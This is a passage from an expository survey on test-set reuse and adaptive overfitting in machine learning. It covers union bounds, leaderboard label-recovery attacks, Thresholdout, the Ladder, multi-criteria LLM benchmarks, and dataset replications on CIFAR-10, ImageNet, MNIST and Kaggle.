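With 100 random copies, this test changed the conclusions for three kinds of probe. Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of named places from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to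 about 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layer. A researcher who compared the final layer only with guessing would have concluded that the layers produced location information that was mostly in the embeddings already.

A network with random weights is still a limited comparison. If a trained layer does no better than a random one at identifying parts of speech, it may nevertheless have the information, since both layers may pass on what the embeddings contain. The choice of what to randomize also changes what the comparison tests. Randomizing everything tests whether training mattered at all, while keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. The paper lists other options, such as randomizing one block, rotating the activations or using a partly trained model, and says researchers should report which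 one they chose.

Beating the random copies also doesn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system that copies its input $X$, either 0 or 1, to two internal units $A$ and $B$ and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off $B$ leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher could report that $A$ alone produces it. Another researcher could switch off $A$ and report the same of $B$. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, but a further intervention rules them out. With the input at 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output to 1, so both units matter. This intervention is easy to find in a system with two units, but in a large network with many redundant paths, nobody knows in advance which interventions to try.

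## The theory of reusing a test set

Testing many models on one test set creates the same problem as testing many places in a salmon's brain. Among a thousand useless models, some will score well by luck. Statisticians can correct for this if all the models exist before anyone looks at a score. The correction fails when developers use earlier scores to decide what to build next, as most do. The test score may then rise above true performance, which is called adaptive overfitting.

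### Models fixed in advance

Let $a(f)$ be the accuracy of a model $f$ on the whole population and $\hat a(f)$ its accuracy on $n$ test examples. If $f$ exists before anyone draws the test set, each test example is an independent trial that $f$ passes with probability $a(f)$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such trials can stray from its expected value:

$$P\big(|\hat a(f)-a(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

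For $k$ models, the probability that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the $k$ separate probabilities, or $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2n}$. This step is known as the union bound. It works even if the models are very similar to each other. Setting the sum equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

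With $n=10{,}000$, $k=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the logarithm is 10.6 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.023. With 95% confidence, all thousand scores are therefore within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin is 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 for a million. Because the error is of order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, a test set of moderate size can be used to evaluate a huge number of models, as long as nobody uses the scores to choose or change the models being tested.

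### Where the proof breaks

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from the same bound and point out that it no longer applies once a model depends on earlier scores. The bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires each model to be fixed before the test set is drawn. A developer who changes the second model after seeing the first one's score breaks this requirement, because the test set has then influenced the second model. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that after such a leak the data can never again be a test set in the strictest sense.

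The proof can be repaired, but at a high price. Suppose the developer plans to submit model $g$ if the first score is above 80% and model $h$ otherwise. Both $g$ and $h$ are fixed in advance, so the union bound covers the plan if it counts both. In general, a score on $n$ examples can take $n+1$ values. The second model could then be any of $n+1$ models, the third any of $(n+1)^2$, and the last any of $(n+1)^{k-1}$. Putting all of these into the union bound gives an error of about

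$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{2n}}.$$

The number of models $k$ is now outside the logarithm. With 10,000 test examples, the guarantee for ten models weakens from 1.7 points to 6.6. For a thousand models it is 68 points, which is too weak to be useful.

A fresh test set for every model would restore the original guarantee, but dividing 10,000 examples among a thousand models leaves ten for each. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends a less strict version for a series of competitions: organizers keep several test sets and turn the old one into a validation set after each round. Another remedy is pre-registration, which means specifying the whole experiment before seeing any results. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes it as a way to discourage adaptivity, which is hard to reconcile with how people develop models.

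### A majority vote that learns the test labels

A simple attack shows that the weak guarantee isn't due to a clumsy proof. Suppose the test labels $y_i$ are +1 or −1 with equal probability and have nothing to do with the inputs, so that every model has a true accuracy of 50%. The attacker submits $k$ random labelings of the test set and sees only their scores.

Let $s_j$ be the share of labels that labeling $j$ gets right minus the share it gets wrong. By chance alone, $s_j$ is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$. If it is negative, the attacker flips every label in labeling $j$, which makes it positive. After flipping, the average advantage is

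$$\mathbb{E}|s_j|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}.$$

For $n=10{,}000$ this is about 0.008, so each labeling is now right on 50.4% of the examples instead of 50%. The attacker then takes a majority vote of the $k$ labelings on every example. The sum of the correct votes minus the wrong ones has mean $k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ and standard deviation close to $\sqrt k$. The majority is right if the sum is positive, which happens with probability

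$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{k\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}}{\sqrt k}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As long as the result is not far above one half, the excess is about $\frac1\pi\sqrt{k/n}$.

| Random labelings submitted | Error bound if all models are fixed (95%) | Expected test accuracy of the majority vote | True accuracy |
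|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 79% | 50% |

The thousand random labelings stay within the 2.3-point bound, because the attacker could have written them down in advance. Only the final vote depends on the scores, and it is off by 10 points. For that reason, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call such attacks adaptive in a relatively weak sense. They also note that such attacks resemble common ways of combining models. A team that averages the models that did best on the test set does something similar without meaning any harm.

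Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the labelings that score below half instead of flipping them. This leaves about half the votes, so the expected accuracy for 1,000 submissions would be about 57%. They simulated a competition on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle computes a public leaderboard from one part of the test labels and determines the winners from the rest. With 4,000 public labels and 8,000 others, the attack steadily improved the public score but did not improve the score on the other labels. The attacker doesn't need to know which labels are public. Rounding the scores, which Kaggle did to five decimal places, is a weak defense because the attack still works when they are off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 points here.

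More classes make the attack harder. Feldman and colleagues proved that if the attacker starts with no knowledge of the labels, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet got some knowledge of the labels from a good model's scores for every class. It chose only between the model's top two guesses for each image, which reduced 1,000 classes to two. With 5,000 submissions, it overfitted by about 3 points. The same number of submissions would gain about 10 points on 50,000 balanced binary labels, by the formula above.

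### The reusable holdout

Attackers who submit random labels are rare, but *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed a similar result from an ordinary way of choosing variables. The simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. The analyst kept an attribute if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and a size of at least one standard error in each. The classifier then added up the 500 kept attributes with the strongest training correlations, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. It scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

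A rough calculation reproduces this number. About 5% of the useless attributes, or roughly 500 of 10,000, pass both checks by luck. On the holdout, these have an average correlation of about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Adding up 500 of them gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.015\sqrt{500})$, about 63%. The analyst checked the attributes against the holdout to guard against false discoveries, but that check inflated the accuracy later measured on it. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have helped, because the same data would still have been used both to choose the attributes and to judge the classifier.

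Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst may do anything with the training set. To check a model, the analyst submits it to the algorithm, which works as follows:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training accuracy. The threshold includes some random noise.
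3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and reduces a budget $B$ by one.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is about 4 points. If a model scores 82% on the training set and 81% on the holdout, the analyst receives the answer 82% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the training score is 95% instead, the analyst receives an answer near 81%, which uses one unit of the budget.

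The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any single holdout example would change the probability of each possible answer only by a small factor. Overfitting means fitting accidents of a particular sample, and answers that barely depend on any one example reveal little about those accidents. The same group had proved in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) that conclusions reached in a differentially private way also hold for the population.

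Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough holdout, all answers are probably within a tolerance $\tau$ of the true values until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout, but the number of times the analyst overfits the training set must grow a little more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a competing method, identifies this cap on "bad" hypotheses as a limitation of the reusable holdout.

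For 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of just one, the theorem's conditions require about 7 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the theorem's constants aren't meant for direct use. In their experiments, they chose a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01 without a proof that these would suffice. With these settings, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the experiment on random labels. In a second experiment, 20 attributes carried a weak signal, enough for a true accuracy of about 61% at best. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the real pattern.

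### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder has a simpler task than Thresholdout, because a competition leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. The organizer chooses a step size $\eta$. When a submission arrives, the Ladder compares its test error with the best published error. If the new error is lower by more than $\eta$, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the best published error.

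With a step of 0.01, a first submission with an error of 0.253 appears as 0.25. A second with an error of 0.246 also appears as 0.25, so the person who submitted it can't tell whether it was slightly better or much worse. A third with an error of 0.236 appears as 0.24.

The proof uses the same repair of the union bound as above, but with far fewer possible histories. The published error can fall at most about $1/\eta$ times, and the history is fully described by when it fell and to what value. For $k$ submissions there are at most $(4k/\eta)^{1/\eta+2}$ histories, compared with about $(n+1)^{k-1}$ for ordinary scores. With $n=10{,}000$, $k=1{,}000$ and $\eta=0.05$, the logarithm of the number of histories drops from about 9,200 to 250. A larger step means fewer histories but coarser answers, and the best compromise gives an error of order

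$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

The Ladder bounds how far the published number can be from the lowest true error among the submissions so far, but gives no guarantee for the other submissions. For 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the full theorem gives a bound of about 16 points, which is worse than the 10-point error that the majority-vote attack produces in ordinary scores. The Ladder's benefit appears with more submissions. At a million, the bound is about 19 points, while the attack would recover practically every test label from ordinary scores.

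The Ladder did much better in practice than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size with a rough significance test. They attacked it with a majority vote of the submissions that had set a new record, since the others revealed nothing. A thousand random submissions set only seven or eight records on average, too few for a vote to gain much, and the published score stayed within the range expected from chance. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings hardly changed. This matters because a leaderboard also has to show real progress.

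In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt added random noise and improved the error bound's dependence on $n$ from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-2/5}$. No mechanism can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, the error for models fixed in advance. One weakness is that a participant with several accounts gets separate feedback through each. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

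### What a worst-case bound can show

All these results concern how far a test score could drift from the truth in the worst case, where someone uses the feedback as effectively as possible. They do not describe how researchers use that feedback in practice. Feldman and colleagues remark that holdouts would be much less useful than they are if the pessimistic bound described practice, and measurements on new test sets have mostly found little adaptive overfitting.

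Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that researchers who use the test set only to see whether their latest model is clearly better than the previous best are in effect running the Ladder. They ignore small differences, so they learn little about the particular test examples. This explanation assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means.

### Benchmarks with many winners

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied benchmarks whose users weight the criteria differently. Language-model benchmarks often report results for several tasks, and a user who cares about mathematics will rank the models differently from one who cares about translation. In their setting, each model has a list of $d$ average losses, one per criterion, and a user may choose any weights and ask for the best weighted average so far.

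Suppose three submissions are scored on two criteria and have losses $(0.1, 0.9)$, $(0.4, 0.4)$ and $(0.9, 0.1)$, where lower is better. With equal weights the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the third submission does not improve on the best average and a Ladder would reveal nothing about it. For a user who cares only about the second criterion, however, the third submission is the best by a wide margin. Each submission is the best so far under some weighting, so each can reveal something about the test set.

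The theorem depends on how many submissions in a row can each become the best by a fixed margin. With one criterion, this number is limited by how often the best loss can fall by that margin. With $d$ criteria and arbitrary weights, it can grow exponentially in $d$, so about $\log k$ criteria are enough for each of $k$ submissions to become the best in turn. Allouah and Duchi then shift each submission's losses slightly by a quantity the attacker wants to know, such as how well a random labeling fits the test set. Since each submission is the best under its own weighting, the leaderboard has to report the shifted value every time, and so answers the same adaptive queries that the Ladder was designed to avoid.

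The table shows how many test examples each kind of feedback requires for a fixed accuracy and confidence, leaving out constants.

| Setting | Test examples needed | Growth when $k$ rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | $\log k$ | 2 times |
| Adaptive models, ordinary scores | $k$ | 1,000 times |
| Adaptive models, scores with well-chosen noise | $\sqrt k$ | 32 times |
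| Adaptive models, best score on a fixed number of criteria | $\log k$ | 2 times |
| Adaptive models, best score on about $\log k$ criteria | $\sqrt k$ | 32 times |

The last two rows assume a carefully designed mechanism. Allouah and Duchi provide one, the Frontier Ladder, which keeps a submission only if it clearly improves the best value under some permitted weighting, and adds noise to what it keeps. Even a leaderboard that names only an approximate winner, without any scores, needs on the order of $\sqrt k$ examples when there are enough criteria. Restricting the weights helps. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of examples needed reaches the $\sqrt k$ scale at about $k$ criteria rather than $\log k$.

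To see whether this matters at realistic sizes, Allouah and Duchi attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They picked two models that tended to fail on different questions and generated thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one of the two models at random. They submitted all the routers, then combined the ones that did well according to the feedback into a final router by majority vote.

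They compared two kinds of restricted feedback. Scalar feedback reveals a router's overall score only if it is a new record. Pareto feedback reveals a router's scores on all the tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials for each benchmark, each time randomly splitting the questions into a reused part and a held-out part. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The score gap is the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score during a trial. The table gives its 90th percentile in percentage points.

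| Benchmark | Criteria | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False-winner rate, Pareto | False-winner rate, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | | 8.4 | 4.1 | 0.952 | 0.485 |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed the scores of about 13,000 of the 32,768 submissions per trial, while scalar feedback revealed almost none. The Pareto attack also needs the scores of the two original models. On every benchmark, the share of trials in which it had those scores equals the false-winner rate, so the attack seems to have succeeded whenever it could start.

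On the three benchmarks where the scalar rates are high, the false winners probably come mostly from picking the luckiest of thousands of submissions, which inflates a score even without adaptivity. Voting can explain little there, because only about two random routers per trial set a record. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions and 2,048 submissions. For a plain average over that many questions, the bound for models fixed in advance is already 17 points.

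Requiring an improvement of at least half a percentage point under some weighting reduced the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities to 0.668 for Pareto feedback and 0.084 for scalar feedback. Larger margins lower the rate further but also hide real improvements.

The attack works without leaked questions or answers, so keeping the test set secret doesn't prevent it. But developers don't normally submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary model development. For benchmarks with many criteria, their results weaken Blum and Hardt's explanation but don't show that scores are inflated. To find out whether they are, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons influenced later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions.

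## How much overfitting new test sets and tuning experiments find

Researchers can test for adaptive overfitting by collecting new test data and scoring old models on it. If years of reuse have inflated a benchmark's scores, the models should score lower on the new data, and the drop should be largest for models whose developers relied most on the old test set.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

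In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny color photographs in ten classes such as "airplane" and "frog". The original photographs came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures filed under about 75,000 keywords. The team looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and drew about 2,000 new pictures from the same keywords in the same proportions. Matching the keywords matters because a class can contain an unexpected mix of objects. The most common keyword in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One author chose candidates by following the original labeling instructions, and another removed the unclear ones. The team ran no classifier on the pictures until the set was complete.

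A year later, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested more models on CIFAR-10 and did the same for ImageNet. They collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to check the labels. The final set had 10,000 images. The table shows some of the results.

| Test set | Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
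|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-15 | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by about 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model of 2018 had the correct label among its top five guesses for 96% of the old images and 90% of the new ones. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the old images, so the drop was about as large as five years of progress.

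The models' ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model stayed first. On ImageNet, PNASNet fell from first to third and the fourth-placed model moved to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

### Why the drops point to harder images

With $\hat a$ again for a model's accuracy on a test set and $a$ for its accuracy on the population behind it, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

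$$\hat a_{\text{old}}-\hat a_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(\hat a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{old}})}_{\text{adaptive overfitting}}+\underbrace{(a_{\text{old}}-a_{\text{new}})}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{(a_{\text{new}}-\hat a_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

Chance is too small to matter much here. With 10,000 new images, the 95% margin is at most one point. For a single model, nothing in the data separates adaptive overfitting from distribution shift (a difference between the populations behind the two test sets). Recht and colleagues therefore looked at how the drop varies across models. A straight line fits the accuracies closely on both benchmarks:

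$$\text{CIFAR-10: } \hat a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,\hat a_{\text{old}}-72.7\%,\qquad \text{ImageNet: } \hat a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,\hat a_{\text{old}}-20.2\%.$$

The slopes are above one, so a model that scores one point higher on the old CIFAR-10 test set scores on average 1.69 points higher on the new one. If later models owed their gains to quirks of the old images, a one-point gain on the old set should shrink on the new one. Some techniques helped much more on the new images than on the old. One is Cutout, which hides patches of the training images. In the 2018 experiment, adding it to one network gained 0.12 points on the old images and about 1.5 on the new.

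A larger share of hard images in the new test set would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a test set might have an easy part and a hard part. Suppose that every model gets the easy images right, and that 10% of the old images and 17% of the new ones are hard. A model that gets half of the hard images right has an error rate of 5% on the old set and 8.5% on the new one, so its accuracy drops by 3.5 points. A model that gets 80% of them right has error rates of 2% and 3.4%, so its accuracy drops by only 1.4 points.

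The fitted lines don't match this simple account exactly. Rewritten for error rates, they become

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } e_{\text{new}}=3.7\%+1.69\,e_{\text{old}},\qquad \text{ImageNet: } e_{\text{new}}=9.2\%+1.11\,e_{\text{old}}.$$

The constant makes the best models look worse when error rates are compared by ratio instead of by percentage points. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model didn't quite double. The constant could come from new images that almost no model gets right, or from inflation that all the models share. Such inflation would leave both the ranking and the slope unchanged.

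The results for older models make shared inflation unlikely to be the main cause. Random features and Fisher vectors were among the best approaches before convolutional networks, and Recht and colleagues wrote their own implementations. These models can't owe much to the years of tuning that followed, yet they lost about as much accuracy as the others, or more.

When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their ImageNet candidates, the models' accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original test set. This is more direct evidence that the drop in accuracy depends heavily on how strictly dataset creators filter images.

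*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a reason why the new ImageNet images were harder than intended. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class, but with only about ten workers per image, this share is a noisy measure. Suppose workers accept a clear image 90% of the time and an unclear one 60% of the time. An image with eight votes out of ten then has a 94% chance of being clear if 90% of the images in its pool are clear, but only a 52% chance if 40% are. Fresh search results contain more unclear images than an already cleaned dataset, so the new images tended to be less clear than old ones with the same vote share. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of the average drop in accuracy remained unexplained.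 Those 3.6 points would include any effect of adaptive overfitting and of any other difference between the two sets.

### The lost MNIST digits

A replication without distribution shift needs test images that someone set aside when the benchmark was new. MNIST's makers prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the NIST handwriting collection that MNIST came from. The published description omitted many image-processing details, so they adjusted their procedure until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel.

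They trained a version of LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s. Its error rate was 0.82% on the official test digits, 0.81% on their reconstruction of the same digits, and 1.08% on the recovered ones. The first two rates nearly match, so the reconstruction did not cause the higher error on the recovered digits. The gap of 0.26 points between the official and recovered digits is about two and a half standard errors, so chance is also an unlikely explanation.

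Nearest-neighbor classifiers, support vector machines and simple neural networks also did slightly worse on the recovered digits, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. The settings that were best on the official digits were usually best on the recovered ones. The exception was a simple network that did best with 700 hidden units on the official digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but all sizes from 300 to 1,100 performed about the same.

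The populations don't match perfectly. High school students wrote about half of the digits in both sets, but the other half of the official set comes from only 48 Census Bureau employees. Those digits are very clean and cause few errors, so this difference probably matters little. If the whole gap is adaptive overfitting, twenty-five years of reuse lowered the measured error count by about 26 per 10,000 digits. That is small in absolute terms but about a quarter of LeNet-5's true error rate.

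### Kaggle's private scores

Kaggle contests provide the same kind of comparison on a larger scale, because participants see only their public scores until the end. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If the organizers split the test data at random, the two scores differ only because of chance and adaptive overfitting.

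Thirty-four of these contests used plain accuracy as the score. In all but one of them, a line fitted to private against public accuracy lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The average difference between the two scores was within about two points in 29 contests, and it was negative about as often as positive. Results were similar in contests with other scoring rules, but error margins for those couldn't be calculated from Kaggle's data.

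The top 10% of submissions showed slightly more divergence. In a contest on insurance purchases with 24,532 submissions, their public scores were about one point too high. In a speech recognition contest with about as many submissions, the top 10% had public scores that were too low. Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. The gaps were least surprising for each team's first submission and most surprising for the top 10%. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order, but choosing the top 10% by public score also favors submissions that were lucky on the public part, even if nobody adapted.

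Five contests had much larger gaps:

- In a robotics contest, the public and private parts came from different distributions, as the organizers confirmed.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but from only seven people, and the organizers split them by person.
- The other three had tiny test sets, with 90, 209 and 400 public examples.

Roelofs and colleagues set these five aside as flawed contests, not examples of adaptive overfitting. That is reasonable for the robotics contest, but less so for the contests with tiny test sets, where the theory predicts the most overfitting. Their own appendix lists small test sets and non-random splits as possible causes of overfitting. The finding that reuse does little harm therefore applies mainly to large test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

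Kaggle participants also know that the private score determines who wins, so they have a reason to distrust small gains in the public score. Academic researchers usually report the same score they used for tuning, so they have less reason to be careful.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

The gaps in these studies are far smaller than the worst-case bounds allow. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) offers one explanation, which is that the models tested are similar to each other. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

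If two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy by chance will also overstate the other's, so testing the second adds little to the risk of a misleading score. For models fixed in advance, the union bound allows about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images before the 95% margin exceeds one percentage point. Mania and colleagues prove that a similarity of 85% allows about four times as many models.

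Allowing four times as many models changes the margin little, because the margin depends on the number of models only through its logarithm. For the original 257,000 models, the same improvement would shrink the margin from 1 point to about 0.96. If we make the stronger assumption that some images are easy for every model and that mistakes on the rest are independent, the number of models rises to about 100 million. Actual models don't satisfy this assumption exactly, since they also agree on many of the difficult images.

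Their theorem requires much more similarity when models are chosen adaptively. With 1,000 models and 50,000 images, $\sqrt k$ could replace $k$ in the bound only if every model the developer might try agreed with one of a limited set of representative models on about 99.98% of images. The measured average agreement of 85% doesn't establish this. Models from an automated search for network designs on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images, but models with their accuracy would agree on about 94% even if their mistakes were independent.

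Similarity explains the stable rankings better than the accurate scores. Yadav and Bottou make the argument with paired comparisons. Suppose one classifier makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 images and another makes 170. If 40 images fool only the first and 10 fool only the second, the comparison depends on just these 50 images. The difference of 30 is then more than four standard errors:

$$\frac{n_{12}-n_{21}}{\sqrt{n_{12}+n_{21}}}=\frac{40-10}{\sqrt{50}}\approx4.2,$$

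where $n_{12}$ and $n_{21}$ are the numbers of images that fool only the first and only the second classifier. This conclusion would hold with 95% confidence even as one of 4,545 comparisons. The classifier's own error rate is much less certain. After only 50 tests, its 95% margin is already 2% ± 0.5%, which is too wide to distinguish it from its rival's 1.7%. Both calculations assume that the comparisons were fixed in advance, so they don't prove that adaptive choices are safe.

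### Many classes are not enough of an explanation

Feldman and colleagues found that a test set with more classes is harder to attack, and they proposed this as a reason benchmarks such as ImageNet have lasted so long. They added that the most effective attacks on ImageNet take some sophistication, so a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to use one by accident.

Having many classes can't be the main reason benchmarks have held up, because those with few classes have held up too. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each. One Kaggle contest, with 1,225 submissions, involved only telling dogs from cats, and it isn't among the five with large gaps. Feldman and colleagues' result concerns people who combine many scores to reconstruct the labels. Someone who only picks the best of a few models gets much less information from the scores, however many classes there are.

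### Tuning 36,000 models

Replications compare the final products of years of research, so they can't show how much any one act of tuning contributed to overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured that contribution in a controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that a developer fixes before training. Choosing them by test score breaks a textbook rule, but many well-known projects effectively do so by tuning and reporting on the same validation data.

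The experiment covered five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a simplified version of MNIST) and three language tasks, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. For each of eight network designs per benchmark, it repeated the following procedure 30 times:

1. Split the data at random into training, validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of hyperparameters and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
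4. Subtract the test score of the validation-tuned model from that of the test-tuned model.

The difference between the two scores is the inflation from tuning on the test set, since both models come from the same 30 candidates and nothing else differs. The experiment required training 36,000 models in total. The table gives the inflation averaged over the eight designs, and the range of the standard deviation of the validation-tuned score across runs.

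| Benchmark | Classes | Test examples | Average inflation (points) | Run-to-run deviation (points) | Runs with no inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.2–0.3 | 48% |
| CoLA | 2 | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.8–1.0 | 20% |
| MRPC | 2 | 750 | 1.28 | 1.2–1.4 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 10 | 736 | 1.13 | 1.8–2.5 | 41% |
| RTE | 2 | 509 | 1.80 | 1.8–2.7 | 26% |

The inflation varies mostly with the size of the test set. MRPC and MNIST-1D have nearly the same number of test examples and similar inflation, although MRPC has two classes and MNIST-1D has ten. In many runs, the same model was best on both the validation and test sets, so tuning on the test set gained nothing.

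Fregonara and colleagues report that the effect was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, but their significance test in effect detects only that the two rules sometimes pick different models. The test-tuned model has the best test score of the 30 by definition, so the inflation can never be negative. Their measure is the share of runs with positive inflation plus half the share with none. It therefore can't fall below one half, and they count the effect as significant when the measure is reliably above one half.

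They also point out that the inflation was smaller than the run-to-run deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations. Each run uses a new test set, so most of that deviation is sampling error. On CIFAR-10, a model with 94% accuracy has a sampling error of about 0.23 points on 11,040 images, which is almost the whole observed deviation. The comparison is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because inflation always raises the score and doesn't average out over many studies as sampling error does.

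They also tested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues' replication. The models tuned on the validation set averaged 86.16% accuracy, and those tuned on the test set averaged 86.12%. Tuning on the test set therefore gave the models an advantage only on that test set, and it did not make them noticeably worse on new images.

The eight designs ranked in the same order under both rules on three benchmarks. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent designs with nearly equal scores swapped places. These rankings use averages over 30 runs, but a leaderboard often has a single run per model, which makes swaps more likely.

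More importantly, the experiments treated every design the same way. On MRPC, the best validation-tuned design was DeBERTa with 86.23%, ahead of RoBERTa with 85.96%. Tuning only RoBERTa on the test set would have raised its score to 87.13% and put it first. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed comparisons favor the test-tuned model. They hope to "normalize" tuning on the test set and want researchers to report it openly. Their results support open reporting, but readers often compare scores from papers that used different tuning rules, and the inflation can then change the ranking.

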